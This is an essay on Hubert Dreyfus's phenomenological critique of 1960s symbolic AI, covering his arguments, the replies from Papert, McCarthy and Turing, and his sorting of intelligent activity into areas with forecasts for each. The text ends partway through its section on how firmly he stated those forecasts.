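# Hubert Dreyfus's critique of AI and its record as a forecast

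## Symbolic AI in 1965 and Dreyfus's first case against it

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher and an early critic of artificial intelligence (AI). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that the programs of the time would reach a limit because they applied explicit rules to explicit symbols, and people mostly do not think that way. He kept up the argument for more than forty years, drawing on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things show up in experience. Unusually for a philosophical argument, it included forecasts of what programs would fail to do, so readers can compare it with what machines have done since.

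### Programs that search

The programs Dreyfus criticized belong to what researchers now call symbolic AI, or "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI), the dominant approach from the 1950s to the 1980s. A symbolic program stores information as symbols and uses rules to turn some arrangements of symbols into others. The rules depend on the symbols' form, not their meaning. *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001) gives the example of a computer that can process the symbol "dog" without any insight into what the word means.

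The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the mid-1950s, is a good example of symbolic AI. It was designed to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. A proof is a chain of permitted steps ending in the formula to be proved. A computer could in principle try every chain, but the number of chains multiplies with each added step and soon becomes too large for any computer to search. The program therefore used heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow the search. Newell had learned about heuristics in the classes of the mathematician George Polya, who wrote a well-known manual on problem solving. According to Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, he took every class Polya taught.

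The same team's General Problem Solver (GPS) was more ambitious. It took any problem with a definite starting point and goal, and rules for moving between them. GPS compared its current position with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation did not yet apply, making it apply became a subgoal. This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell* lists this method, called means-ends analysis, among the human heuristics that the two programs codified, along with backward chaining, which starts from the goal and works out what must come just before it. According to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, GPS set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade.

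Newell and Simon wanted their programs to solve problems correctly and in the way people do. They had people talk aloud while solving problems, then compared the transcript, or protocol, with a record of the program's steps. A close match would make the program a theory of how the person thought.

Simon was confident about where this would lead. On 14 November 1957, at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh, he announced that the world now contained machines "that think, that learn and that create". Within ten years, he predicted:

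- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new theorem in mathematics;
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

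Simon gave the speech, but the printed version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), makes clear that its content was joint work. Dreyfus opened his own paper with it and did not exaggerate it. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the same boast, including the promise that machines would in "a visible future" handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind.

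### A philosopher at RAND

In the early 1960s Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His students told him that computers had made those theories obsolete, and that Marvin Minsky's AI laboratory at MIT would soon have a machine that could know and perceive on its own. According to Brey, Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in California. Through Stuart, RAND hired him as a consultant to assess Newell and Simon's AI work there. He gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964, and the paper followed in December 1965.

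Dreyfus drew the philosophy behind his doubts mainly from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On Heidegger's account, people meet a situation as already meaningful, rather than first registering neutral objects and then working out what they are for. In Brey's example, a carpenter at work sees a hammer as something to drive nails with, but sees it as a weapon when there is an intruder. Merleau-Ponty added that people cope with most of what they meet through trained bodily skill in perceiving and moving, mostly without consulting any rule. If this is right, symbolic AI has the order backwards, since people abstract separate facts and rules from a situation only after they have made sense of it.

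Surprisingly little of this is explicit in the 1965 paper. In a footnote, Dreyfus cites Merleau-Ponty on the idea that intelligence may need a body, but declines to defend the idea there. He does not mention Heidegger. He relies on Pascal, William James, Michael Polanyi, the Gestalt psychologist Max Wertheimer and, above all, Ludwig Wittgenstein.

### Early success, then trouble

Dreyfus began with AI's record so far. Chess was his favourite example, but he saw the same pattern throughout the field. Quick success on easy tasks set off a burst of optimism, and then very little further progress followed.

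In problem solving, the Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the 52 theorems its makers gave it. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes, without heuristics. Dreyfus enjoyed this comparison because Newell and Simon believed that heuristics were central to human thinking. But the comparison also counts against Dreyfus, because Wang's program beat a more human-like one by doing something no human would do. A machine does not always need a human method to get the result.

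GPS solved the cannibals and missionaries puzzle and others about as hard. In December 1962 Newell reviewed the problems of organising such programs and admitted that most were still unsolved to some extent. Dreyfus found no later report of progress on them. Nobody disputes that the difficulties were real. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell turned increasingly to the "limitations and inflexibilities" of his first programs, and he and others made vast progress on them over thirty years. At least one prediction also missed its deadline. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program for school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would now deny that within three years machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory, but in 1963 they were not doing so.

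Translation had the earliest success and the clearest failure. Anthony Oettinger produced a mechanical dictionary in 1954, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research. This work mainly produced a better understanding of how complicated syntax and meaning are. By then Oettinger called the outlook for fully automatic high-quality translation "grim", and his Harvard laboratory dropped its work on Russian to concentrate on English syntax.

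Pattern recognition had no easy first success. Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to recognise hand-printed letters, but in nearly all of them a programmer had to choose the features to look for. The main exception, by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler, generated its own features and recognised five letters. In 1957 one researcher promised that within about two years a machine would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 the best estimates put such a machine five years away. By 1963 Oettinger expected that, for the foreseeable future, machines would handle only very uniform material such as typescript.

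All this is decent evidence that people inside the field had overpromised, but weak evidence that progress had a limit, since the field was about ten years old. Dreyfus partly conceded this when he wrote that only experiment could determine how far faster machines and cleverer heuristics would go. To show that the slowdown reflected a limit, he needed to explain what caused it.

### Three things people do and programs do not

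Dreyfus argued that people avoid the difficulties that programs run into by using three abilities that programs lack.

Fringe consciousness, a term Dreyfus adapted from William James, is awareness of things one is not attending to, like the ticking of a clock that one notices only when it stops. Dreyfus found an example in one of Simon's chess protocols. The player begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook". Only then does he calculate that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he has a queen check and wins the rook. Dreyfus called the calculation "counting out" and agreed that a program can do it, but he asked how the player came to notice the rook. The player can hardly have checked every piece and its possible defenders, since Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a player considers well under 100 positions for one move. Dreyfus thought the player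 "zeroed in" because cues from all over the board, none of which he considered individually, made that corner look promising.

Dreyfus argued against the possibility that the player had counted out unconsciously. If unconscious counting is fast and accurate, it should continue until the best move comes to mind, and the player would have no reason to switch to slow conscious counting halfway. If it is inaccurate, doing the same thing consciously would not obviously improve it. The argument is clever but leaves a gap, because a rough, fast filter followed by a slow, careful check is a sensible arrangement, and both stages could be computations.

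Dreyfus argued that GPS lacked the ability to tell the essential from the accidental. In one comparison of a student's protocol with the program's trace, Newell and Simon noted five discrepancies. At one point the student applied a rule to a whole formula, then went back and decided that he should have applied it only to the left side. Nothing in GPS corresponded to that correction. Dreyfus thought the student had understood what the rule was for and so saw that a second application would just undo the first.

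The programmers had already encountered this problem in a version of GPS that made plans. They sorted its twelve logical operators into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes (such as turning "P or P" into "P"), and four "inessential" ones, which make small changes (such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P"). The program first solved a simplified problem that left out the small changes, then used the solution as a plan. But people did the sorting before the program ran, and Dreyfus thought the sorting was the step that took insight.

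Dreyfus drew his point about tolerance of ambiguity from the problems of machine translation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had described a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Any reader takes "pen" to mean a playpen, knowing roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought that no program could do this except by a trick that would fail on the next example, and that the obvious remedy of giving the machine a universal encyclopedia was unrealistic. Dreyfus added that people do not remove ambiguity altogether. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another, perhaps a mile off, to a fellow physicist at Los Alamos. The phrase remains vague in both cases but is precise enough for its purpose.

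Dreyfus thought that recognising a face or a painter's style takes all of these abilities together. He took from Wittgenstein the point that members of a family may resemble one another without sharing any single trait. A checklist of traits will therefore not capture the resemblance.

### From difficulties to limits

Dreyfus argued that researchers treated every setback as temporary because they took for granted what he called the associationist assumption, that all thinking can be analysed into simple, determinate operations. (He did not split this into four separate assumptions until 1972.) He complained that the evidence for it was circular, because Newell and Simon first adopted it as a working hypothesis, used it to excuse the mismatches between protocol and trace, and then cited the programs as support for it.

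There was a better argument for AI, which Dreyfus took seriously. The brain is a physical thing, mathematics can describe physical processes, and a digital computer can work through the mathematics, so a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain. He granted this but denied that it shows anything about how people think. A computer can calculate in discrete steps how a chemical solution settles into equilibrium, but the solution does not go through those steps. Building intelligence by simulating the brain this way was also impractical, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take prohibitively long.

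So far Dreyfus had shown, at most, that optimism about AI was unfounded. He admitted that his argument did not yet set a limit on how closely clever heuristics might approximate human results. To find a real limit, he turned from how programs process information to the information itself, and drew one argument from each of the three abilities.

Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its jockey and its past form. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and now and then such a fact decides the race. A program that examines every possibly relevant fact will never finish, and one that rules some out in advance will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Sampling the neglected facts at random does not help, because the program would need a list of them, and nobody can write that list outside closed systems such as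 chess. Dreyfus said that people keep this open-ended mass of facts on the fringe of consciousness until one of them matters.

*The regress of plans.* To solve an ill-defined problem, a program must separate the essential facts and operations from the rest. A planning program could do this for it, but the planning program would have to make the same distinction among its own materials, which would require another planner, and so on until a human made the distinction by hand. People avoid this regress because they start from a need, often only a vague sense that something is unsatisfactory, and find out what they wanted as they solve the problem.

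Dreyfus argued that interpreting words is circular for a computer that can use only determinate meanings. Each word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings also depend on context, so the computer would have to fix the meaning of every word before it could fix any of them. He saw the same problem in chess. Whether a piece is in "danger" depends partly on whether a forced mate is possible, but defining that possibility requires already knowing which pieces are in danger. A human player leaves all these terms slightly vague and makes them only as precise as the move requires.

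All three arguments depend on the premise that a digital computer must receive information as separate, unambiguous items before it can process it. If that is true, the problems Dreyfus described follow fairly quickly. He applied the premise to all digital computers, but his evidence came from the symbolic programs of the previous decade. Neural networks, which learn numerical connection strengths from examples, would later cast doubt on the premise. Dreyfus did not claim that no machine could be intelligent. He recommended pairing computers with people in the short run and looking for an entirely different kind of machine in the long run.

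The paper's title refers to Dreyfus's closing comparison of AI to alchemy. Alchemists were so successful at extracting quicksilver from what looked like dirt that they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Dreyfus thought AI researchers had likewise mistaken an early success for a first step, and that the field was close to the limit of what it could do.

### The reply from the field

Brey reports that Newell and Simon attacked the paper vigorously and that RAND released it over their objections. Simon later said he resented "the RAND name attached to that garbage". He had some cause to feel insulted, since Dreyfus had accused him of keeping silent about his chess program's defeats and had presented the whole chess story as a model of how to produce "intellectual smog".

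The longest answer came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT. His draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), is rude, funny and uneven, but several of its criticisms address Dreyfus's argument itself.

Papert's neatest reply is to the circle of meanings. By Dreyfus's reasoning, nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, because x must be settled before y and y before x. Yet x is 100 and y is 1. It is also legitimate to define a thing in terms of itself, if one does it properly. Programmers define the factorial of n as n times the factorial of n − 1, and stop the descent by setting the factorial of 0 to 1. This answers the circle as Dreyfus stated it, because mutual dependence alone does not stop a computer. It is a weaker answer to the worry about relevance, because in Papert's example somebody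 has already written down the right two equations. Papert agreed that resolving ambiguity was a serious practical problem in getting machines to handle speech, text and scenes.

Papert said the horse-race example committed the "superhuman human" fallacy. The machine will sometimes miss the decisive fact, but so will the bettor, so Dreyfus had shown that computers lack an infallible judgement that people lack too. A stronger version of the objection is that, unless people reliably notice the goldenrod, the example shows no difference between them and a machine that uses a sensible short list.

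Papert used the term "unthinkable fallacy" for treating one's own failure to imagine a method as proof that none exists. Dreyfus had written that a machine could never see the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, as a solid in one orientation and then the other. It could register only an ambiguous flat figure. Papert pointed to a program by Adolfo Guzman that combined individually ambiguous local cues to interpret a whole scene as three-dimensional objects, and said that adapting it to the cube would be trivial. He also noticed the gap in Dreyfus's argument about the rook. Chess programs already had a routine that picked out plausible moves before the search began, which roughly corresponded to zeroing in, while the search corresponded to counting out.

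He had only a general reply to the planning regress, which was that telling the essential from the accidental takes knowledge, and the early programs had almost none. This left open whether they played badly because they were computers or because they lacked knowledge.

Papert also criticized Dreyfus's evidence. He observed that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, and never considered what a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Most of Dreyfus's examples came from a 1963 anthology of the earliest papers, which would make any field look as if it had stopped, and a newer chess program had since beaten Dreyfus himself. Papert saw the apparent stagnation as a sign of maturity, because researchers had moved from building whole showpieces to working on specific technical problems, as aircraft engineers had before them.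 The point about capacity is the most damaging, because Dreyfus's claim that the boundary was near depended on it and his paper gave no answer.

The rest of Papert's memo addresses Dreyfus's tone and his honesty as a reporter. Papert defended Simon at length, and on at least one count convincingly. Dreyfus had accused Simon of announcing, in a 1962 article, a program that would play highly creative chess endgames. The article described rules that human subjects followed to find mating combinations, and Simon used "program" as an analogy. Four months later, a paper from Simon's side rated the play of three chess programs as "mediocre", including one by Newell, Shaw and Simon and two from Los Alamos and IBM. This part of the memo also includes Papert's jibes about phenomenologists and his insistence that Dreyfus was incompetent. These points give reason to distrust Dreyfus as a historian of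 the field, but they do not affect his three arguments for a limit.

Dreyfus expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He reissued it with a new introduction in 1979, and with another in 1992 under the title *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He and Stuart also wrote *Mind over Machine* (1986), on human expertise.

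## The four assumptions and the arguments against them

Dreyfus (1972) argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that AI researchers stayed confident despite disappointing results because they treated certain beliefs about people as axioms. If the mind must work like a digital computer, the right program must exist, and a failure only means that nobody has found it yet. Dreyfus thought these beliefs were hypotheses that the success or failure of the programs should test.

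In 1965 he had bundled the beliefs together as the associationist assumption. He now took it apart by asking what would have to be true for a person to work as a digital computer does, taking in separate items and relating them by rules. He arrived at four claims:

- *Biological:* the brain processes information in discrete steps, using something like on/off switches.
- *Psychological:* the mind works on bits of information by following formal rules.
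- *Epistemological:* it is possible to formalise all knowledge, that is, to state it as explicit rules that a machine can apply without judgement.
- *Ontological:* everything that matters for intelligent behaviour consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation.

Separating the assumptions was useful because different researchers needed different ones. Newell and Simon wanted programs that thought as people do, so they needed the psychological assumption. Marvin Minsky's group at MIT mostly wanted programs that got the right results, so it needed only the epistemological and ontological assumptions.

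Dreyfus wanted experiments to test the assumptions, but he also claimed that the last three lead to contradictions, which would refute them without any experiment.

### Brains and switches

The biological assumption grew out of the discovery that a nerve cell either fires a pulse or does not. In the 1940s, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated nerve cells as logic gates, the small circuits that computers combine to calculate.

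Dreyfus answered that whether a device is digital depends on what carries the information, not on whether its parts switch on and off. If each pulse stands for a definite item, the brain is digital. If the number of pulses per second carries the information, the brain is using a continuous quantity, as a slide rule uses length, and is analogue. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested in 1956 that nerve messages depend on such things as the density of pulses. Physiologists had also found that cells add up incoming signals in a graded way before they fire. Von Neumann concluded that the nervous system was part digital and part analogue, but Dreyfus read him as suggesting that it was purely analogue.

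The biological assumption is that the brain processes information digitally. Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, remarked that hardly anyone still believed this by the early 1970s and that nobody argued with Dreyfus about it. Dreyfus pointed out that even a digital brain might be a mass of randomly connected cells and work nothing like one of Newell and Simon's programs.

Even if the brain is analogue, digital machines might still be able to do what brains do, because a digital machine can track a continuous quantity as finely as its memory allows. Dreyfus went too far when he treated biology as evidence against them. He even suggested that if the width of a nerve fibre filters its signals, as Jerome Lettvin of MIT had proposed, there might be no formal description of the process, but engineers have equations that describe filters well.

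The assumption would gain support if physiologists found that each pulse stood for a definite item and that slight differences in rate and timing had no effect. The evidence Dreyfus cited suggested otherwise.

### Describing by rules and following rules

Newell and Simon claimed that brains and computers were both general-purpose devices for manipulating symbols, though not that they were built alike. The psychologists George Miller and Ulric Neisser and the philosopher Jerry Fodor held similar views. The idea was attractive because a computer applies rules with nobody inside it, whereas older theories that explained thought by rules in the mind seemed to need somebody in there to apply them.

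Dreyfus thought the word "information" made the idea that people process bits look more plausible than it was. In the mathematical theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948, a bit is the information a receiver gains by learning which of two equally likely alternatives the sender chose. A page of nonsense can carry as many bits as a page of meaningful text. People take in information in the everyday sense, but it does not follow that they process bits.

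Dreyfus's main argument was that a process can fit a set of rules or equations without using them. Fodor had argued that because people judge depth from a texture gradient (the way the grain of a surface looks finer as it recedes), the nervous system must compute derivatives, and so must go through a sequence of elementary operations. Dreyfus returned to his 1965 example of the chemical solution, now imagining one made of ions (charged particles) that did the same job by settling into equilibrium. A digital computer might take centuries to solve the equations for it, while the ions settle in moments. Dreyfus thought the solution does not calculate at all, just as planets do not solve differential equations to stay in orbit. It would therefore be silly to call it an extremely fast computer, or to say it has found a clever short cut like a chess master's.

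This is one of the best arguments in the book, but it is easy to overstate. It shows that people don't necessarily follow the rules that fit their behavior. It does not show that people are like the solution, because some things that rules describe, such as a running computer program, work by following those rules.

Miller and his colleagues thought that a complete description of behaviour should also serve as a set of instructions for it. Dreyfus tested this idea on the task of picking a red square out of a group of coloured shapes. The instructions might begin with counting the sides. The person following them then needs instructions for finding a side, perhaps by checking whether points lie on a straight line, and more instructions for finding the points. It is also unclear what the instructions for telling red from blue would be. If the instructions stop at some point, Dreyfus saw no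 reason why they should stop there and not earlier.

Dreyfus was less convincing when he argued that no coherent level of description could contain such rules. A physicist can describe the energy that reaches the ear, and a listener hears a tune. Dreyfus thought that psychologists who put a "sensory input" between the two were confusing them. When Fodor asked how people hear physically different sequences of tones as the same melody, Dreyfus replied that they hear them as similar because they sound similar, which doesn't answer the question. A computer has levels of organisation above its transistors, and Dreyfus conceded that people could legitimately use a computer as a model of the mind, provided they recognised the model as a hypothesis.

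Newell and Simon's comparisons between a person's protocol and a program's trace were a reasonable way to test the psychological assumption. Dreyfus complained that they covered only tasks people could describe aloud as they worked, and that each program matched one person, after its makers had adjusted it to fit. Newell and Simon reported five discrepancies, and he likened this to a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. He knew that good theories survive anomalies. For sixty years after Newton's original calculation, for example, theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the Earth. But Newton's theory already worked elsewhere, and physicists kept working on the discrepancy.

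If a program predicted the steps, delays and mistakes of many people on tasks its makers had not seen, that would be good evidence for the psychological assumption. A failed prediction is mainly evidence against the particular program, and only a long series of failures would be evidence against the assumption.

### Rules for applying rules

Even if people do not follow rules, it might be possible to write rules that produce the same behaviour. A cyclist stays upright by shifting weight, but a rule can describe the result: steer along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do not need to consult this rule, even unconsciously. Dreyfus found the same idea in Minsky and in Alan Turing, the mathematician who defined what a digital computer is. Their argument required only that such rules exist for all non-arbitrary behaviour and that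 a computer could use them to reproduce it.

Physics seemed to support them, because a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, as Dreyfus had already granted in 1965. But a computer that solved the equations for a brain would be processing facts about the brain's chemistry, not the facts the person was thinking about. Being describable by equations does not make a brain a computer, any more than it makes a boat or an aeroplane one. Physics gives no particular reason to believe Minsky's stronger claim, that a machine could reproduce intelligence by matching, sorting and combining data about the world.

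Dreyfus now also had a figure to support his earlier claim that such a simulation was impractical. H. J. Bremermann had calculated that nothing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass, so a computer as heavy as the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, would have processed fewer than 10^93 bits. This limit rules out some exhaustive searches, but it is a poor argument against simulating brains, because it doesn't establish how much detail a simulation would need and still allows a one-kilogram machine to process up to 2 × 10^50 bits a second.

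Linguistics offered better support, because Noam Chomsky and his colleagues had found formal rules that separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Dreyfus accepted this achievement but pointed out that it concerned only competence, or what speakers are able to do. It left out performance, or what speakers do on a particular occasion, which a machine needs in order to talk to people.

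Dreyfus's example was a variation on Bar-Hillel's toy box. In a conversation about promising authors, somebody says, "The idea is in the pen." Listeners notice the odd usage but understand it anyway. A machine programmed only with rules about what size of object fits into which kind of pen would have to reject the sentence or guess. Adding a rule for odd uses would help only until a speaker broke that rule too.

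Dreyfus concluded that a program's behaviour must be either strictly rule-governed or arbitrary. The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books, described heuristic programs in a way that allows a third possibility. Each state of the machine follows from the program and the states before it, but the instructions generate strategies that may help to find a solution, without guaranteeing one. Such a program could try several readings of an odd sentence and keep the one that suited the conversation.

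Dreyfus also admitted that people might be wrong to feel that they can always break one more rule, and he turned to Wittgenstein for a stronger argument. A rule does not specify when and how to apply it. If all orderly behaviour requires rules, then applying a rule requires a second rule, such as one for recognising the situation, and applying the second requires a third. People do manage to speak, so the regress must stop. According to Wittgenstein, it stops wherever the demands of the situation make the rule's meaning obvious.

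The regress stops in a computer too. At the lowest level, the hardware responds to a hole in a card or a point in a television picture without a rule telling it how. Dreyfus acknowledged this, so the regress alone is not an argument against machines. It refutes only the view that applying a rule always requires another rule. To extend the argument to machines, he had to show that data without context cannot add up to an understanding of a situation. His case against the epistemological assumption therefore depends on his case against the ontological one.

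A set of explicit rules that handled odd sentences its writers had not foreseen would be evidence for the epistemological assumption, while rules that needed a new patch for each new case would be evidence against it. A digital machine that learned to handle such sentences from examples would be harder to count as evidence either way, because it runs on rules but nobody has written down rules for the skill.

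### Facts without a situation

Minsky estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand facts to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, should be enough for very great intelligence. He suggested that anyone who doubted this multiply the figures by ten. Dreyfus doubted that knowledge comes in countable units. He argued that recognising a chair as a chair requires understanding how it relates to other things and to people. This involves the shape of the human body, the custom of having furniture and the fact that people get tired, none of which is a self-contained item either.

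Dreyfus traced the ontological assumption back through Leibniz, who wanted an alphabet of human thoughts, to Plato. Wittgenstein gave it its purest statement in the *Tractatus*, an early work he later attacked. Physics had made the assumption plausible by successfully treating the universe as a set of interacting elements, and computers made it attractive because they take in data as separate items.

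John McCarthy, who directed AI research at Stanford, defined a situation as the complete state of affairs at an instant. One of his formulas meant "I am at home in situation s". Dreyfus objected that a person can be at home while out in the backyard, or be inside a house they own without being at home, because they have not moved in yet. He argued that although the universe is in only one physical state at any moment, there may be as many situations as there are people. The objection is right about McCarthy's definition, but it does not rule out a better one that adds facts about who lives where and what counts as moving in.

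Dreyfus said that the number of facts was not the basic problem. Bar-Hillel had argued that people know infinitely many, but a machine could derive new facts from a finite stock, and better indexing might one day let it search an enormous store. It would still have to work out which facts matter and what they mean in the case at hand. For example, everyone knows how big boxes and pens are. At home, that knowledge suggests that the pen in "The box is in the pen" is a playpen, but if someone whispers the sentence in a James Bond film, the same knowledge may suggest a writing pen.

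One remedy is to tell the program the context. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA, proposed a tree of contexts, with the broadest at the top and narrower ones branching off below. Dreyfus asked how the program would recognise any of them. It would have to know that people's clothes may be relevant and that the number of insects in the room usually is not. But which features are relevant depends on a broader context, which the program must also recognise by its features. The broadest context is human life in general, which people do not recognise by its features because they are already in it. The programmer seems to need either an endless series of contexts or a final one that nobody can define.

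A program might avoid this by guessing the context from several weak clues, interpreting the words accordingly, and revising the guess if the result made no sense. Papert had pointed out with his pair of equations that mutual dependence does not stop a computer. But the program would still face the relevance problem, because it would have to pick its clues from an open-ended supply.

Dreyfus suggested that people manage because they treat each situation as a continuation of the last. This left open how the series begins. Babies respond in fixed ways to nipples and smiles, and he allowed that a machine might also start with a few built-in responses and learn the rest. He said that no AI work at the time took this approach, and he doubted that it would succeed, because he could not see how fixed responses become flexible. Children do make that change, so he agreed that his argument must have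 left out at least one possibility. He proposed that there are no facts apart from situations, so people never have to build a situation out of facts.

Minsky had admitted that the programs in his 1968 collection would "bog down inexorably as the information files grow". A program that kept finding the right facts as its store grew, in situations nobody had prepared it for, would support Minsky's view, but if people always had to select the facts beforehand, that would support Dreyfus.

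### Body, situation and needs

In Part III of the book, Dreyfus described how people get by without such a store, starting with the body. Someone learning to drive follows rules slowly and awkwardly until the body takes over. Following Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus denied that the driver then keeps following the same rules unconsciously. He thought perception was a bodily skill too. To feel that a cloth is silk, a person has to move their hand in a certain way and expect certain sensations. These expectations shape what people perceive, so someone who reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake tastes neither at first.

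Minsky's group was trying to build a mechanical arm guided by a television camera. A simple version had picked up blocks, but Dreyfus passed on a rumour that a more elaborate arm, built by 1965, had still not moved because the calculations for a flexible arm are so difficult. He argued that people do not need these calculations. In his account, someone waving a hand about happens to touch something, finds this satisfying, and does it again. This is a plausible account of how skills begin, but an odd argument against machines, because a program can also make random movements and repeat the ones that work.

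Dreyfus answered the relevance problem with the idea of situation. The philosopher Charles Taylor had extended the horse-race example for him. A bettor who reads that the jockey's mother died yesterday sees at once that it matters, because he wants to pick a winner and knows what it is like to strain to win. A machine given this fact and the news that the jockey's second cousin has become a dogcatcher would have to work out the likely consequences of both. Dreyfus concluded that people mostly do without an inner model of the world, because what they are doing already organises the world around them.

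What people are doing depends on their needs, so a programmer might give a program a list of goals and specify how much each one matters. Dreyfus replied that people often discover what they need only when they get it. A man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman, but he did not have that need before he met her. Dreyfus inferred that a digital machine cannot have needs like this because it is always in one definite state. The inference is doubtful, because a machine in a definite state can store a vague goal and narrow it down with experience. His better point was that needs affect what people notice in the first place, whereas the programs of the time used their goals only to rank the available options. But he gave little reason to think that later programs had to work the same way.

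Dreyfus also conceded that he saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were enough like a human's. His claim was about digital computers, but he had granted that they could in principle simulate any physical process, presumably including such an agent's nervous system. If so, his argument limits only what digital computers can do when programmed with explicit rules and facts.

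### Turing's and McCarthy's replies

Turing had considered a similar objection long before, that nobody can write rules saying what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. He was prepared to accept this for "rules of conduct", but thought it was much harder to be sure that there are no complete "laws of behavior", which would describe what a person will in fact do. Failing to find such laws does not show that there are none, since somebody who saw only the output of an unfamiliar program might never work out its rules.

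Dreyfus called this a good answer to Wittgenstein, but asked why the burden of proof should fall on those who doubt that the laws exist. He argued that behaviour may be orderly, and the body may obey physics, without any laws relating separate facts about the world to what a person does. That reply is fair, but it leaves the question open, because Turing had given no positive reason to expect such laws and the failures of AI could not rule them out. In a letter answering Williams's review, Dreyfus accepted that AI's failures so far do not prove intelligent machines impossible. He insisted that optimists still had to show how to program the human context or do without it.

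McCarthy (1986) made the same logical point about common sense in *Reply to Dreyfus's*. The problem of giving machines common-sense knowledge was "indeed unsolved to this day", but that did not make it unsolvable. He had proposed his own approach in 1958 and had always expected it to be difficult. One important tool, formalised nonmonotonic reasoning, arrived only in the late 1970s. It allows a program to withdraw a conclusion when new facts come in. For example, a program can conclude that a bird can fly, then withdraw that conclusion when given the fact that it is a penguin.

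McCarthy also questioned the evidence from experience that much of Dreyfus's case depends on. Recognising that two things are alike feels immediate, but people can observe very little of what their brains do, so the process may have parts they never notice. This weakens any argument from how thinking feels, though it does not show that the hidden parts are symbolic rules. McCarthy allowed that intelligence might need processes other than logical inference.

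Dreyfus and his brother had suggested that a child learns how liquids and solids behave by building up a stock of typical cases, without a theory. McCarthy replied that this requires an ability to recognise similarity, which they had not described. He argued that the child would have to match the parts of one case to the parts of another, as well as compare the cases as wholes. He also could not see how their "typical" cases differed from the generality one expects of a theory.

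McCarthy's view of the problem was closer to Dreyfus's than their quarrel suggests. In a later paper, which the SWI-Prolog project keeps online, he wrote that in ordinary life the known facts are incomplete and that nothing limits in advance which facts may be relevant. He still thought that nonmonotonic reasoning was the right tool. It lets a program assume that a horse is healthy until something suggests otherwise, but the program also needs a way to identify goldenrod as relevant to the race. McCarthy wrote that the machine would have to "decide for itself what information is relevant".

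## What Dreyfus forecast and what happened

Near the end of the 1965 paper, Dreyfus turned his argument into forecasts. He sorted intelligent activity into four areas, according to how far each depends on the three abilities he thought programs lacked. For each area he named the kind of program that suited it and predicted how far digital computers would get. In brief:

| Area | Character | Examples | Suitable program | Forecast |
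|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter; people learn by repetition | Memory games, mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Decision tree, list search | Programmable |
| Non-formal | Depends on meaning and context that nobody has made explicit; people learn from examples | Riddles, translation in context, varied and distorted patterns | None | Not on digital computers |
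| Simple formal | Meanings are explicit and independent of context; people learn by rule | Nim, checkers, proofs in decidable mathematics, reading a typed page | Algorithm, or a search of limited size | Programmable |
| Complex formal | Like simple formal in principle, but too large to calculate out; people learn by rule and practice | Chess, go, proofs in undecidable mathematics, complex patterns in noise | Search cut down by heuristics | Only to a small extent |

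Dreyfus thought researchers had mistakenly treated these areas as a continuum, and so took success at checkers as a sign that success at chess and eventually at conversation would follow.

The line between the two formal areas is the weakest part of the scheme. Papert pointed out that chess and checkers both have exact rules, and that both are too large for a computer to play out every game to the end. A checkers player has about 7 legal moves per turn and a chess player about 30, so looking six moves ahead means about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. That difference is large, but it is one of quantity, and faster machines could be expected to narrow it. Dreyfus granted that the difference was one of degree but said it became one of kind in practice.

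In an "undecidable" domain of mathematics, no single procedure can settle every statement, but a program can still find proofs of particular theorems, as mathematicians do. Dreyfus's forecast here was therefore a prediction about how well programs would search for proofs.

### How firmly he said it

Dreyfus hedged some of this. He admitted that only experiment could show how far better heuristics would go, and he wrote that "the boundary may be near". Twenty pages later, however, he wrote that the boundary "is near" and that staying optimistic "borders on self-delusion".

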